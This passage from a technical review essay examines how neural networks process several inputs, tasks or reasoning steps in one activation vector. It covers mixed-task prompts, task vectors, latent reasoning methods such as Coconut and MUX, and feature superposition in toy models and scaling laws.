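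Tasks can also conflict indirectly. Naming a word's ink colour and pressing a button to identify the word are tasks with different inputs and responses. But a network that has also learned to read aloud will respond to the word with speech, which interferes with naming the colour.

The maximum number of tasks a network can do at once should be the size of the largest group in which no two tasks conflict. Petri and colleagues tested this prediction on 480 small networks, each trained on 4 to 30 tasks. It almost perfectly matched the largest number of tasks each network could do at once with at least 90% accuracy.

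They then calculated how many tasks can run together as networks grow. If someone can choose the most compatible tasks, the number grows in proportion to network size. If the tasks are chosen at random, the expected number grows much more slowly, so larger networks can run a smaller fraction of their tasks together. The later journal version, *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2021), repeats the conclusion that even modest sharing limits how many tasks can run in parallel.

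Networks could avoid these conflicts by learning a separate representation for each task, but they would lose the benefits of sharing. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) cites evidence that shared representations make learning faster and help networks generalise. *Navigating the Trade-Off Between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) finds the same trade-off in deep convolutional networks and shows that training can control it. Whether the networks share representations depends on whether they are trained on tasks one at a time or together.

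The theory doesn't directly give a limit on multiplexing. Petri and colleagues treat conflicts as binary, and they fixed some of their networks' weights so that tasks with the same kind of input had to share a representation. Their networks also had no codes to keep signals distinguishable when those signals shared neurons. The theory fits Havasi and colleagues' networks better, because their subnetworks avoided sharing features, though this left each subnetwork with far fewer weights.

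### What determines the cost

For random codes, the effects of the number of signals, the width of the network and the amount of information needed from each signal can be combined in one estimate. When N signals of equal length share a d-dimensional vector, scoring an item from a list picks up crosstalk along only one direction. If the part of each signal that matters lies in r dimensions instead, the readout picks up crosstalk along all of them, and the ratio of crosstalk to signal is about

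√((N − 1) × r/d)

With eight signals in 768 dimensions, the crosstalk is 0.10 times as large as the signal if the readout needs one dimension, 0.84 times if it needs 77, and 2.6 times if it needs all 768. For N signals in d dimensions and a readout that needs r dimensions, the crosstalk becomes as large as the signal when (N − 1) × r equals d. This is close to the point where the signals would no longer fit in separate subspaces.

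*Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (2026) similarly argues that, in compressed images, crosstalk can contain more energy than the image being recovered but has no systematic bias along any fixed direction that later layers read. Reconstructing a whole image or passage of text depends on many more such directions than predicting a class label, which may depend on only a few.

The estimate applies to a sum before any nonlinear layer, and training can reduce the crosstalk by moving signals into different subspaces. It also doesn't determine how many dimensions a task needs, which is hard to predict. When Menet and colleagues processed four images at once instead of one, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on photographs of house numbers, compared with 1.9 on CIFAR-10. Both tasks have ten classes, and accuracy with one image was almost the same, at 97.2% and 97.5%. Recognising digits may need fewer features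 than telling animals and vehicles apart.

Which task is harmed most also depends on whether we measure the drop in accuracy or the percentage increase in mistakes. Accuracy fell by more points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the number of mistakes rose by 28% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on house numbers.

Extra width helps only if the network has dimensions to spare. Wider layers clearly helped in the forgetting tests by Cheung and colleagues, but the largest frozen T5 model lost more accuracy from mixing two inputs than the smallest one did. The larger model was also much more accurate with one input, and may have needed more of its dimensions to do this.

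## Do language models hold several tasks or reasoning steps in one activation?

A language model can hold a mixture of tasks in one activation vector, even without being trained to. There is less evidence that models hold several alternative reasoning steps in one vector, except when the training target is a sum of steps. Unlike DataMUX, most of these models have no assigned codes, and all the signals come from a single prompt.

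### Prompts that mix several tasks

Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Xiong and colleagues mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt, so that the query had several correct answers. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on prompts with 20 examples of each task in random order and recorded the probability of each task's correct answer.

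One set of prompts contained the additions from the first section, with answers in numerals, English, French or Spanish. In the second set, the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent, or write its name in upper case. The third set contained pairs of numbers joined by "@", and the tasks were to copy the first, copy the second, or add them. In the last set, the tasks were to write the first or last letter of a word, in lower or upper case.

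In all four sets, each model gave at least two tasks a median probability clearly above zero, but the probabilities didn't match each task's share of the examples. For one addition prompt, Llama-3 gave the four correct answers 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, although each task had a quarter of the examples. GPT-3.5 gave the capital a much higher probability than the continent, and all three models gave the last letter of a word almost no probability.

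Because the text these models learned from may have included mixed lists like these, Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters from scratch. Its eight tasks were to return the first, second, and so on up to the eighth character of a string, and each training prompt contained examples of only one task. When a test prompt contained equal numbers of examples of the second and sixth tasks, the model gave each task's answer a probability of about 50%. When the researchers varied the proportion of examples, the probabilities shifted to match. A second model, trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9, behaved similarly.

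### Uncertainty or parallel computation

A spread of output probabilities doesn't show that a model carried out several tasks in parallel. Xiong and colleagues offer a rough formula for their results:

P(output | prompt) ≈ sum over tasks of P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Any good predictor should behave like this when the prompt leaves the task uncertain. The formula describes the output, which many different computations could produce.

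In the addition prompts, for example, the sum of 91 and 83 is 174 in every language, so the model may calculate it once and be uncertain only about how to write it. The prompts with "@" are better evidence, because copying and adding give different numbers. But even there, the model could split its output between the two copying tasks with very little parallel work. An attention head that puts half its weight on each number would pass on the average of their vectors, which would make both numbers likely outputs.

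The shared activation vector also matters only for the first token of the answer. In French, 174 is "cent soixante-quatorze", and once the model has written "cent", its prediction for the next token no longer has to cover Spanish or numerals. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse, and say it keeps ordinary text generation from using several tasks at once. They suggest that Superposed Decoding, a 2024 method that feeds sums of token vectors back into the model to write several continuations together, might get around this.

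They also prove that a transformer with seven layers can perform K tasks at once if each attention layer has K heads. The network runs every task on every example, checks which task gives that example's answer, and weights each task's answer to the query by how many examples that task fits. Because different heads carry out different tasks, this is closer to a partition than to a superposition. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

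### Mixing task vectors

Changing the activations provides stronger evidence. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues introduced the task vector, an activation vector that represents the task in a prompt. Researchers record the vector at a chosen layer while a model reads examples of the task, then insert it at the same layer while the model processes a new query without examples. If the model still performs the task, the vector was enough to specify it.

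Xiong and colleagues recorded task vectors from Llama-3 8B for prompts with one task and for prompts that mixed tasks. They plotted the vectors in two dimensions, with axes chosen to separate the tasks as well as possible. In this plot, the vector for a mixture of two tasks lay roughly on the line between the two single-task vectors, and the vector for an equal mixture of three tasks lay near the middle of the three. The mixed vectors could still differ from a simple average in the thousands of dimensions the plot leaves out.

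They then made the mixture themselves. For the two copying tasks, the inserted vector was

V = λ × V(copy first) + (1 − λ) × V(copy second)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. They inserted it into 100 new queries for each value of λ, and on average both answers received substantial probability. An average like this could hide a model that picks one task on half the queries and the other task on the rest. However, in the same experiment with translation into German and Italian, the two correct translations were usually the two most likely outputs for a query. One vector that is a weighted sum of two task vectors can therefore make later layers produce both answers.

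Inserted mixtures gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than real mixed prompts did, and the split between the two answers followed λ less closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that adding task vectors is sufficient to produce the effect but doesn't fully explain it. The vector also contains instructions rather than finished answers, and these instructions, to copy or translate a number, take few steps to carry out. The experiment doesn't show whether later layers could carry out two long calculations from one mixed vector.

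Larger models seem to handle more tasks at once. Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six tasks that start from a two-digit number, such as doubling or squaring it. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among the model's six most likely outputs. The count generally rose with model size, and the probabilities came closer to each task's share of the examples. But larger models are also better at squaring numbers when that is the only task, and the count doesn't correct for this.

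### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Language models usually solve multi-step problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. At each position, the last layer's activation vector determines a probability for every possible token. The model picks one token, and that token's vector becomes the next input. If two next steps are equally promising, the text includes only one of them.

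*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method in which the model uses the last layer's activation vector directly as its next input instead of choosing a token. It does this a fixed number of times, then returns to text and gives its answer. Papers call these vectors continuous thoughts or latent tokens, but "reasoning vectors" is a plainer name.

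Coconut learns from problems with written solutions. After some ordinary training, one or two reasoning vectors replace the first written step, then more vectors replace the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. The training objective scores only the text after the vectors. It doesn't specify what the vectors should contain or require them to represent alternatives.

The table shows GPT-2's results on two tests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. ProsQA gives a list of statements about invented categories, such as "Every zumpus is a timpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. Solving it by reasoning means finding a chain of statements that links the person to the right category, while avoiding dead ends.

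| Version | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's training, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Hao and colleagues suggest that Coconut does well on ProsQA because its vectors can hold several possible next steps. To see which steps these were, they made the model return to text after one or two vectors and measured the probability it gave each possible next category. In one puzzle, the most likely category was "lempus" (33%) after one vector and "rorpus" (87%) after two. "Rorpus" follows from a different first step, "grimpus", so a model that had committed to "lempus" would have had to go back to reach it.

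This is suggestive, but it has the same problem as the mixed prompts. A reasoning vector is what the model would normally use to predict its next token, so it will favour several tokens whenever the model is uncertain. The model can also reread the puzzle at every step, so "rorpus" might not depend on anything the first vector held.

### A search frontier in one vector

In theory, reasoning vectors could make searching much faster. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. Written reasoning has to follow either B or C first, and may have to come back to try the other. A reasoning vector could instead hold the sum of the vectors for B and C, and the next one could hold the sum for D and E. This would be a breadth-first search, which advances one step at a time from all the places it has just reached, called its frontier.

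Zhu and colleagues prove in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can search a graph this way. According to the summary in *MUX*, the number of vectors it needs equals the graph's diameter, which is the distance between the two nodes that are farthest apart. For a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and writes out its reasoning, the corresponding bound grows with the square of the number of nodes. Gozeten and colleagues add that training each vector towards a distribution over possible steps leads a model to explore those steps in parallel.

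Cui, Dai and colleagues (*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, 2026) tested whether trained models do something similar to breadth-first search. They used GPT-2 with an improved version of Coconut's training. On mathematics problems, the model reasoned in vectors for one to five steps, then wrote out the rest. They repeated this 100 times for each problem with random sampling. The average number of different next steps rose from 19 after one vector to 20 after two, then fell to 16 after five, whereas in a breadth-first search the number of candidates should keep growing.

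Written reasoning led to far fewer different next steps, about 4 after one written step and 1 after five. But a school mathematics problem rarely has 20 sensible next steps, so many of the vectors' continuations must have been mistakes. After five vectors, at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 69% of problems, compared with 44% for written reasoning. The vectors left more possibilities open but didn't help the model choose between them, since the most common answer was correct for only 39% of problems, compared with 44% for written reasoning.

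Models can also process a mixture of tokens without special training. Soft Thinking feeds an ordinary pretrained model the average of several likely tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The title of a 2026 study of this method by Wu and colleagues calls language models "single-threaded reasoners", which suggests that a mixed input isn't enough to make a model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

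### Shortcuts and placeholders

The last two rows of the Coconut table raise a more basic doubt about whether the model uses its reasoning vectors at all. On ProsQA, removing the vectors but keeping the training schedule lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, so nearly all of Coconut's advantage there comes from training on written solutions that are gradually removed. On GSM8K, the vectors seem to help, since replacing them with pause tokens lowers accuracy by 10 points.

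*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) found the same pattern by stopping the models' reasoning early. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, models that reason in vectors rarely needed any of their six vectors to reach their usual answer, whereas models that reason in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained single models to answer directly, with written reasoning, or with vectors, using the same data for all three modes. On the logic tests, using vectors changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with answering directly.

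Vectors gave these combined models only a small benefit, even on arithmetic, where models trained only to reason in vectors needed some of them. Vectors improved accuracy by 5.9 points in one of four comparisons and by 0.9 in another, and slightly reduced it in the other two. Learning three modes at once may have made the vectors less useful.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the reasoning they had produced for a different multiple-choice question, either as written steps or as vectors. With swapped written steps, Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With swapped vectors, it went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Three other models showed a similar contrast. Swapping the vectors did change 8% to 23% of answers, but it hardly affected overall accuracy.

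Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders. This reasonably describes these models on this test. But the models had learned to use reasoning vectors on logic puzzles and were tested on exam questions from many subjects, so the vectors could have carried useful information about puzzles and still been useless for the exam.

The researchers also trained Coconut models on data with deliberate shortcuts. When option C was correct in 75% of training questions, the model chose C in about 70% of its later mistakes, compared with 30% after balanced training. In another test, they added a passage related to the correct answer to some training questions. Accuracy then approached 100% on test questions with such a passage and fell to 13% on those without one. These results show that Coconut doesn't prevent shortcuts, but not that its reasoning vectors cause them, because ordinary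 training on the same biased data might have had the same effect.

Cui and colleagues compared Coconut with three methods that give the vectors more guidance. CODI trains the activation vector just before the answer to match the corresponding vector in a model that reasons in writing. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that has to reconstruct each written step from its vector. CoLaR trains each vector to match the average of several consecutive token vectors. Just before the answer, the researchers added noise with about 100 times the magnitude of a typical reasoning vector. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2 1B.

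| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

On ProsQA, noise that should have destroyed the vector's content made almost no difference to three of the methods. The comparison with written reasoning is less informative, because the noise there affected only the last token before the answer and left the earlier steps available. The score of 0.4% in that case is also far below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, which means that the noise stopped the model from giving valid answers.

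From these and other tests, Cui and colleagues infer a trade-off in which stronger guidance reduces shortcuts but also the number of alternatives a vector can hold. Their evidence that it reduces the number of alternatives is mixed. With GPT-2, the average number of different final answers was 16 for Coconut and 3 for CoLaR, but 14 for SIM-CoT, which also gives strong guidance. With Llama, all four methods averaged between 6 and 10, and CoLaR had slightly more than CODI.

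The best evidence that reasoning vectors contain reasoning comes from maths problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used each model's output weights to find the ten tokens that each vector favoured most. When the models answered correctly, these tokens contained a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of cases. One problem was to work out how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The number 30 appeared in an early vector, 40 in a later one and 70 in the last. In this example, the vectors work like a compressed written solution, holding successive steps rather than alternatives.

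The question is still open for other domains. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a causal study of latent reasoning in chess, argues that a model's weights matter more than the vectors it feeds back.

### Training vectors towards a weighted sum

*MUX* responds to the shortcut findings by giving every reasoning vector its own target, made from the tokens of one written step. Suppose the step is "5+5" and its three positions have weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, scaled to add up to 1. The target value for each distinct token is the sum of its weights, so "5" gets 4/7 + 1/7 = 5/7 and "+" gets 2/7.

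These two numbers are enough to recover the order, because "55+" would give "5" a total of 6/7 and "+55" would give it 3/7. With equal weights, all three orders would give "5" two thirds and "+" one third, so the target would record which tokens occur and how often, but not their order.

The general condition is that no two different sets of positions may have the same total weight. If the weights are α₁ to α_S for a step of S tokens, this means that

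c₁α₁ + c₂α₂ + … + c_Sα_S ≠ 0

whenever each c is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one of them isn't 0. *MUX* proves that a step of known length can be recovered exactly from its target if and only if this condition holds. Weights that shrink by a constant factor satisfy it at every length if the factor is a fraction between 0 and 1. Some irrational factors fail. With a factor of about 0.618, the golden ratio minus 1, the first position weighs exactly as much as the second and third together, so "5++" and "+55" have the same target.

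During training, the model's output weights turn each reasoning vector into a probability for every token, and the objective penalises differences between these probabilities and the target. The objective also rewards correct answers and, as in CODI, can train the activations at the answer to match those produced by written reasoning. When the trained model solves a problem, it uses each reasoning vector itself as the next input, as in Coconut.

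The guarantee of exact recovery applies only to the target, not to the vector the model learns. Most of the experiments with constant-factor weights use a factor of 0.9. For a step of 11 tokens, the closest totals then differ by only 0.000004, and a trained model won't match its target that closely. A factor of 1/2 would make the smallest gap more than 100 times as large. But the last token would then get about 0.05% of the weight, compared with 5% for a factor of 0.9, so training would do little to make the model learn it.

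Exact recovery also made only a modest difference to accuracy. Llama-3.2 1B scored 54.2% on GSM8K with equal weights, and 55.0%, 55.2% and 57.2% with three kinds of weights that allow exact recovery. *MUX* suggests this is because the order of tokens in steps like "60/2=30" is often easy to guess.

### Results on mathematics and search

*MUX* compares methods in 32 settings, using four language models, four mathematics tests and two kinds of written solutions for training. In every setting, its method was the most accurate of those that reason in vectors, and in 15 it was also more accurate than written reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for models trained on solutions written as equations.

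| Method | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.1% | 30.9% | 38.3% | 39.5% |
| CODI | 43.7% | 55.6% | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| MUX | 48.1% | 56.7% | 65.0% | 68.1% |
| Written reasoning | 44.1% | 61.6% | 71.5% | 71.7% |

MUX used six vectors here, and written reasoning took about 2.4 times as many tokens. The weighted sums don't account for the whole result. MUX's accuracy with Llama-3.2 1B fell to 48.7% without the part of training that matches activations at the answer. SIM-CoT's accuracy fell further, to 31.6%, so the weighted sums seem to be a better target than SIM-CoT's reconstructed text.

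Two further tests involve search. In the first, the model receives four digits and puts a plus or minus before each to make the smallest non-negative total. For the digits 2, 5, 4 and 8, the possible totals after one digit are 2 and −2, and after two digits they are 7, 3, −3 and −7. The best final total is 2 − 5 − 4 + 8 = 1. MUX trains each vector towards an equally weighted sum of all the totals reachable at that point. The weights can be equal because the order of the totals doesn't matter.

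A tiny transformer trained this way solved 99.6% of the problems, compared with 98.9% for Gozeten and colleagues' method, 92.8% for Coconut and 84.6% for written reasoning. On a version of the Game of 24 where the task is to determine whether five cards can make 24, MUX scored 88.7% and Gozeten and colleagues' method 85.0%.

The first test clearly shows superposition. The transformer's vectors have 32 numbers, while four digits can produce totals anywhere from −36 to 36, so the totals can't all have perpendicular directions. After three digits, one vector may have to represent eight totals at once. But the model is trained to produce this superposition, because each training target already lists the whole frontier, even though *MUX* describes parallel search as able to "naturally emerge from serial supervision". The paper's proof that reasoning vectors can carry out breadth-first search also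 doesn't use superposition, because it gives every node in the graph two entries of its own.

*MUX* also checks what the vectors contain by reading out the top five tokens from each one. In mathematics, these included 68.6% of the tokens in the matching written step, compared with 12.5% for CODI. In the search test with four digits, they included 90.4% of the reachable totals, compared with 13.6% for Coconut. MUX should do well on this measure because its training optimises the same readout. Coconut still solved 92.8% of the search problems, so its vectors may hold the totals in a form that this readout misses.

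### Does the answer depend on the vectors?

*MUX* argues that its training targets prevent the reasoning vectors from becoming nearly identical, a collapse that underlies many shortcuts. Different steps have different targets, so the vectors must also differ if the training error is low enough. The proof is sound, but a model could produce a distinct, readable vector for every step and still compute its answer directly from the question, without using the vectors.

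To address this, *MUX* measures how much attention the last layer pays to the reasoning vectors while producing the answer. At the final token before the answer, MUX's vectors received 0.54 times the attention they would get if the model spread it evenly over all earlier positions, compared with 0.30 times for CODI's. MUX's vectors therefore get more attention than CODI's, but less than an average earlier position does. Attention is only indirect evidence that the answer depends on a vector. Swapping the vectors between problems, as Zhang and colleagues did, would test this directly.

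## How do features in superposition differ from multiplexed inputs?

Features in superposition are properties of a single input, whereas multiplexing adds separate inputs together. Training sets the features' directions, most features are absent most of the time, and nobody checks that every feature can be recovered. Multiplexing therefore shows that networks can work on sums, but it provides little evidence about what ordinary models do.

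According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. As with random codes, there can be far more of these directions than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues argue that language models need the extra directions because they store information about far more things than they have neurons. These include people with only a modest public presence, who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens.

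### A network that stores and recovers features

To test whether training produces such directions, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model with made-up features. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A table of weights W compresses the list into d numbers, h = Wx, and the network uses the same weights to rebuild the input:

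x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction. The learned bias b adds a constant to each result. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by an importance that the experimenters choose.

Without ReLU, the network learns only as many features as it has dimensions. Its loss is roughly

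sum over features of Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + sum over pairs of Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of its direction. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of crosstalk. Suppose two features of importance 1 have to share one dimension. Leaving one out costs 1. Storing them in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, costs 2, because each feature causes a full-sized error in the other's readout.

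ReLU greatly reduces the error from the second option. When only one of the two features is active, the error in the other's readout is negative, so ReLU removes it. Errors remain only when both features are active and partly or wholly cancel.

Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p. Dropping one feature gives an expected squared error of p, and storing both in opposite directions gives 2p², so storing both is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02. At p = 0.01, the ReLU readout accounts for 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout accounts for only half, however rare the features are, so a poor result from a linear readout doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

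### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon from the first section appears only when features are rare. When all five are always active, the network represents only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represents all five as the pentagon.

In a regular pentagon with directions of length one, each feature's direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A negative bias can remove the two 0.31s, but it also lowers the 1, so the directions have to be longer. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the output is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Elhage and colleagues' trained pentagons show this kind of compensation.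 The compensation works less well for weak signals, and a value of 0.5 would come back as 0.28.

The arrangement fails when features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1. The network then returns 0 for both and 0.45 for feature 2, which is inactive and whose direction lies between theirs. A better readout couldn't fix this, because the sum of directions 1 and 3 equals 0.62 times direction 2.

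Sparsity determines how often two or more features are active at once. At 90% sparsity, 59% of inputs have no active features, 33% have one and 8% have two or more. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would have two or more, and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

### Shapes and sharp transitions

Elhage and colleagues also trained larger versions, including one with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much room each feature gets, they define its dimensionality as

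Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / sum over all j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is direction i scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the pentagon, each feature scores 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, so the five together account for both dimensions.

The scores clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes. Opposite pairs give 1/2, triangles 2/3, tetrahedra 3/4 and pentagons 2/5. Many of the larger arrangements consist of these small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature gets crosstalk only from other features in its own shape.

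Changes between arrangements can be abrupt. When one feature in the pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs and dropped that feature. Features that always occurred together tended to lie at right angles to each other, or side by side if there was no room, while features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

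Elhage and colleagues say that the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may partly be a quirk of their setup. Work by Shi and colleagues supports this, because a related toy model with a different training objective favours one large block of overlapping features over many small shapes. It seems safer to conclude more generally that networks learn overlapping directions when features are sparse, and three outside groups replicated the basic experiments.

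### Why sparsity creates room

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long, mostly zero vector from a few measurements. If h = Wx has fewer entries than x, infinitely many vectors x produce the same h. One standard method picks the x whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which tends to be sparse.

In the pentagon, for example, direction 1 is also 1.62 times the sum of its two neighbours. An activation vector along direction 1 could mean that feature 1 has a value of 1, for a total of 1, or that its two neighbours each have a value of 1.62, for a total of 3.24. The method correctly picks feature 1. It fails when features 1 and 3 are both active, because feature 2 alone gives a smaller total.

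With suitable directions, such as random ones, this method recovers every combination of up to k active features out of n if the number of dimensions is at least proportional to k × log(n/k). The required number of dimensions therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

A layer in a neural network can't easily run this search, because it involves solving an optimisation problem for every input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if a single inner product has to recover each feature, about k² × log n dimensions are enough, and no arrangement can do much better. For a million features (n) with 20 active at once (k), k × log(n/k) is about 220 and k² × log n is about 5,500. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so these are not estimates of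 actual widths, but they show how many more dimensions a simple readout can need.

Adding a bias and a nonlinearity to each readout barely changes the result. ReLU helped a lot in the two-feature example because that example averaged over inputs and tolerated rare failures, whereas the proof requires accuracy on every allowed combination.

Garg and colleagues also show that features' storage directions needn't be nearly perpendicular to each other, though that arrangement is convenient. Instead, each feature's readout direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' storage directions, as in the first section's tilted readout.

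The common claim that a layer can hold exponentially many features depends on the number active at once staying fixed. If each new feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, it adds crosstalk, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Without constant factors, their formula allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time.

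### Polysemantic neurons and compositional codes

If a layer has more features than neurons, and each feature affects at least one neuron, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can be polysemantic even when there are no more features than neurons, as with the rotated directions in the first section. A network could also multiply x and y by computing (x + y)² and (x − y)², since their difference is 4xy. A neuron that computes x + y would respond to both inputs, even though there are only two features in two dimensions.

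Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training. Shi and colleagues describe how random starting weights may favour the same neuron for several features, and how noise or a penalty on activations can then keep those features on that neuron.

To separate these cases, Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires every feature in the set to have a direction that overlaps with another's, and a single decoder to be able to recover all of them to a chosen accuracy. Elhage and colleagues require only that features outnumber dimensions. Under either criterion, the answer depends on which features we count, and nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model.

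Composition saves neurons in a different way, by describing an object as a combination of features. In the first section's example of four colours and four shapes, a compositional code uses eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. The densest code uses only four, but a linear readout can find every colour and shape in the compositional code.

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Thirteen on/off neurons have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible states, enough to store 13 features that occur in any combination or 8,192 objects that never occur together. Sparse features fall in between. If at most two of 100 features are active at once, there are only 5,051 combinations, so 13 neurons have enough states for all of them. Having enough states doesn't guarantee a simple readout, but ruling out most combinations makes room for more features.

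### Comparing features with inputs

Multiplexing combines both strategies. The inputs in different channels can occur in any combination, but each channel holds only one input at a time. The table compares multiplexing with the toy model and with what researchers usually assume about language models.

| | Multiplexed inputs | Features in the toy model | Features in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
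| Each signal | A sentence or image, stored as a vector | One number | Usually assumed to be one number |
| Source of the codes | Usually a random draw by the designer | Training | Training |
| Presence | Every channel is full | Rare, by design | Assumed to be rare |
| Number of signals | Usually 2 to 40 | Known, such as 5 in 2 dimensions | Unknown |
| Independence | Inputs usually unrelated | Independent unless linked on purpose | Many features occur together |
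| Decoder | Trained on the right answer for each channel | Trained on the true value of each feature | Later layers, with no target for each feature |
| Success | A right answer for every input | Low total error, weighted by importance | Accurate prediction of the next token |

The difference in sparsity partly depends on what we count. When DataMUX mixes 20 sentences, each position contains one token from each sentence. Each of those tokens could be any of the 30,000 in the vocabulary, so there are 600,000 possible pairs of sentence and token, and exactly 20 of them are present. By this count the input is extremely sparse, which is why so many tokens can be recovered from 768 dimensions.

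This sparsity may not last beyond the input. In later layers, each channel has to hold everything the network has computed about its sentence. If one sentence activates 50 features at some layer, 20 sentences activate 1,000, which is more than the layer's 768 dimensions. Multiplexing reduces the sparsity that feature superposition depends on. This could help explain why some larger pretrained models lost more accuracy when their inputs were mixed, although nobody seems to have tested it.

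A feature's direction identifies a property, such as red, while a channel's code identifies which input has that property. Channel codes avoid the earlier confusion over which shape is red because they give "red" a different direction in each channel. Elhage and colleagues don't address this problem.

The standards of success differ too. The toy network can ignore three of its five features if they matter little, and a language model can presumably do the same with rare facts, but a multiplexed network has to handle every sentence it is given.

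### What multiplexing can and can't tell us about features

Multiplexing gives some evidence that a network can do useful computation on a sum before separating its parts. Trained networks process mixtures of inputs through many layers and still give a separate answer for each input. They do this with every channel full, which is in some ways harder than handling a few active features. But as we saw earlier, some of these networks divide their neurons among the inputs, so a correct answer for every channel doesn't prove that the inputs overlapped in every layer.

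The experiments also don't show that ordinary models work this way. Murahari and colleagues trained their network to separate its inputs, but it failed to converge until they first trained it to copy them. An ordinary language model never gets a mixture of unrelated texts, or a separate target for each text in one.

We also can't infer what a trained model's feature directions look like from random channel codes. In the toy model, these directions depend on how important and how common the features are, and on which ones occur together. The toy model shows that training can produce overlapping directions without anyone assigning them, but only for made-up features.

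### Superposition and scaling laws

Some recent evidence comes from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) adapts the toy model so that some features are more common than others. It controls the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights, or with a reversed version that pushes every feature's direction towards length one.

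With little superposition, the loss came mainly from features the network left out, so its decline depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features and the loss came from their overlaps. The loss was then inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, d, across a wide range of feature frequencies, because squared overlaps average about 1/d, as they do for random codes, and the squared error grows with them.

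Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the model's output weights, which contain one direction per token. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. At that rate, doubling the width removes about 47% of this part of the loss, compared with 50% in the toy model.

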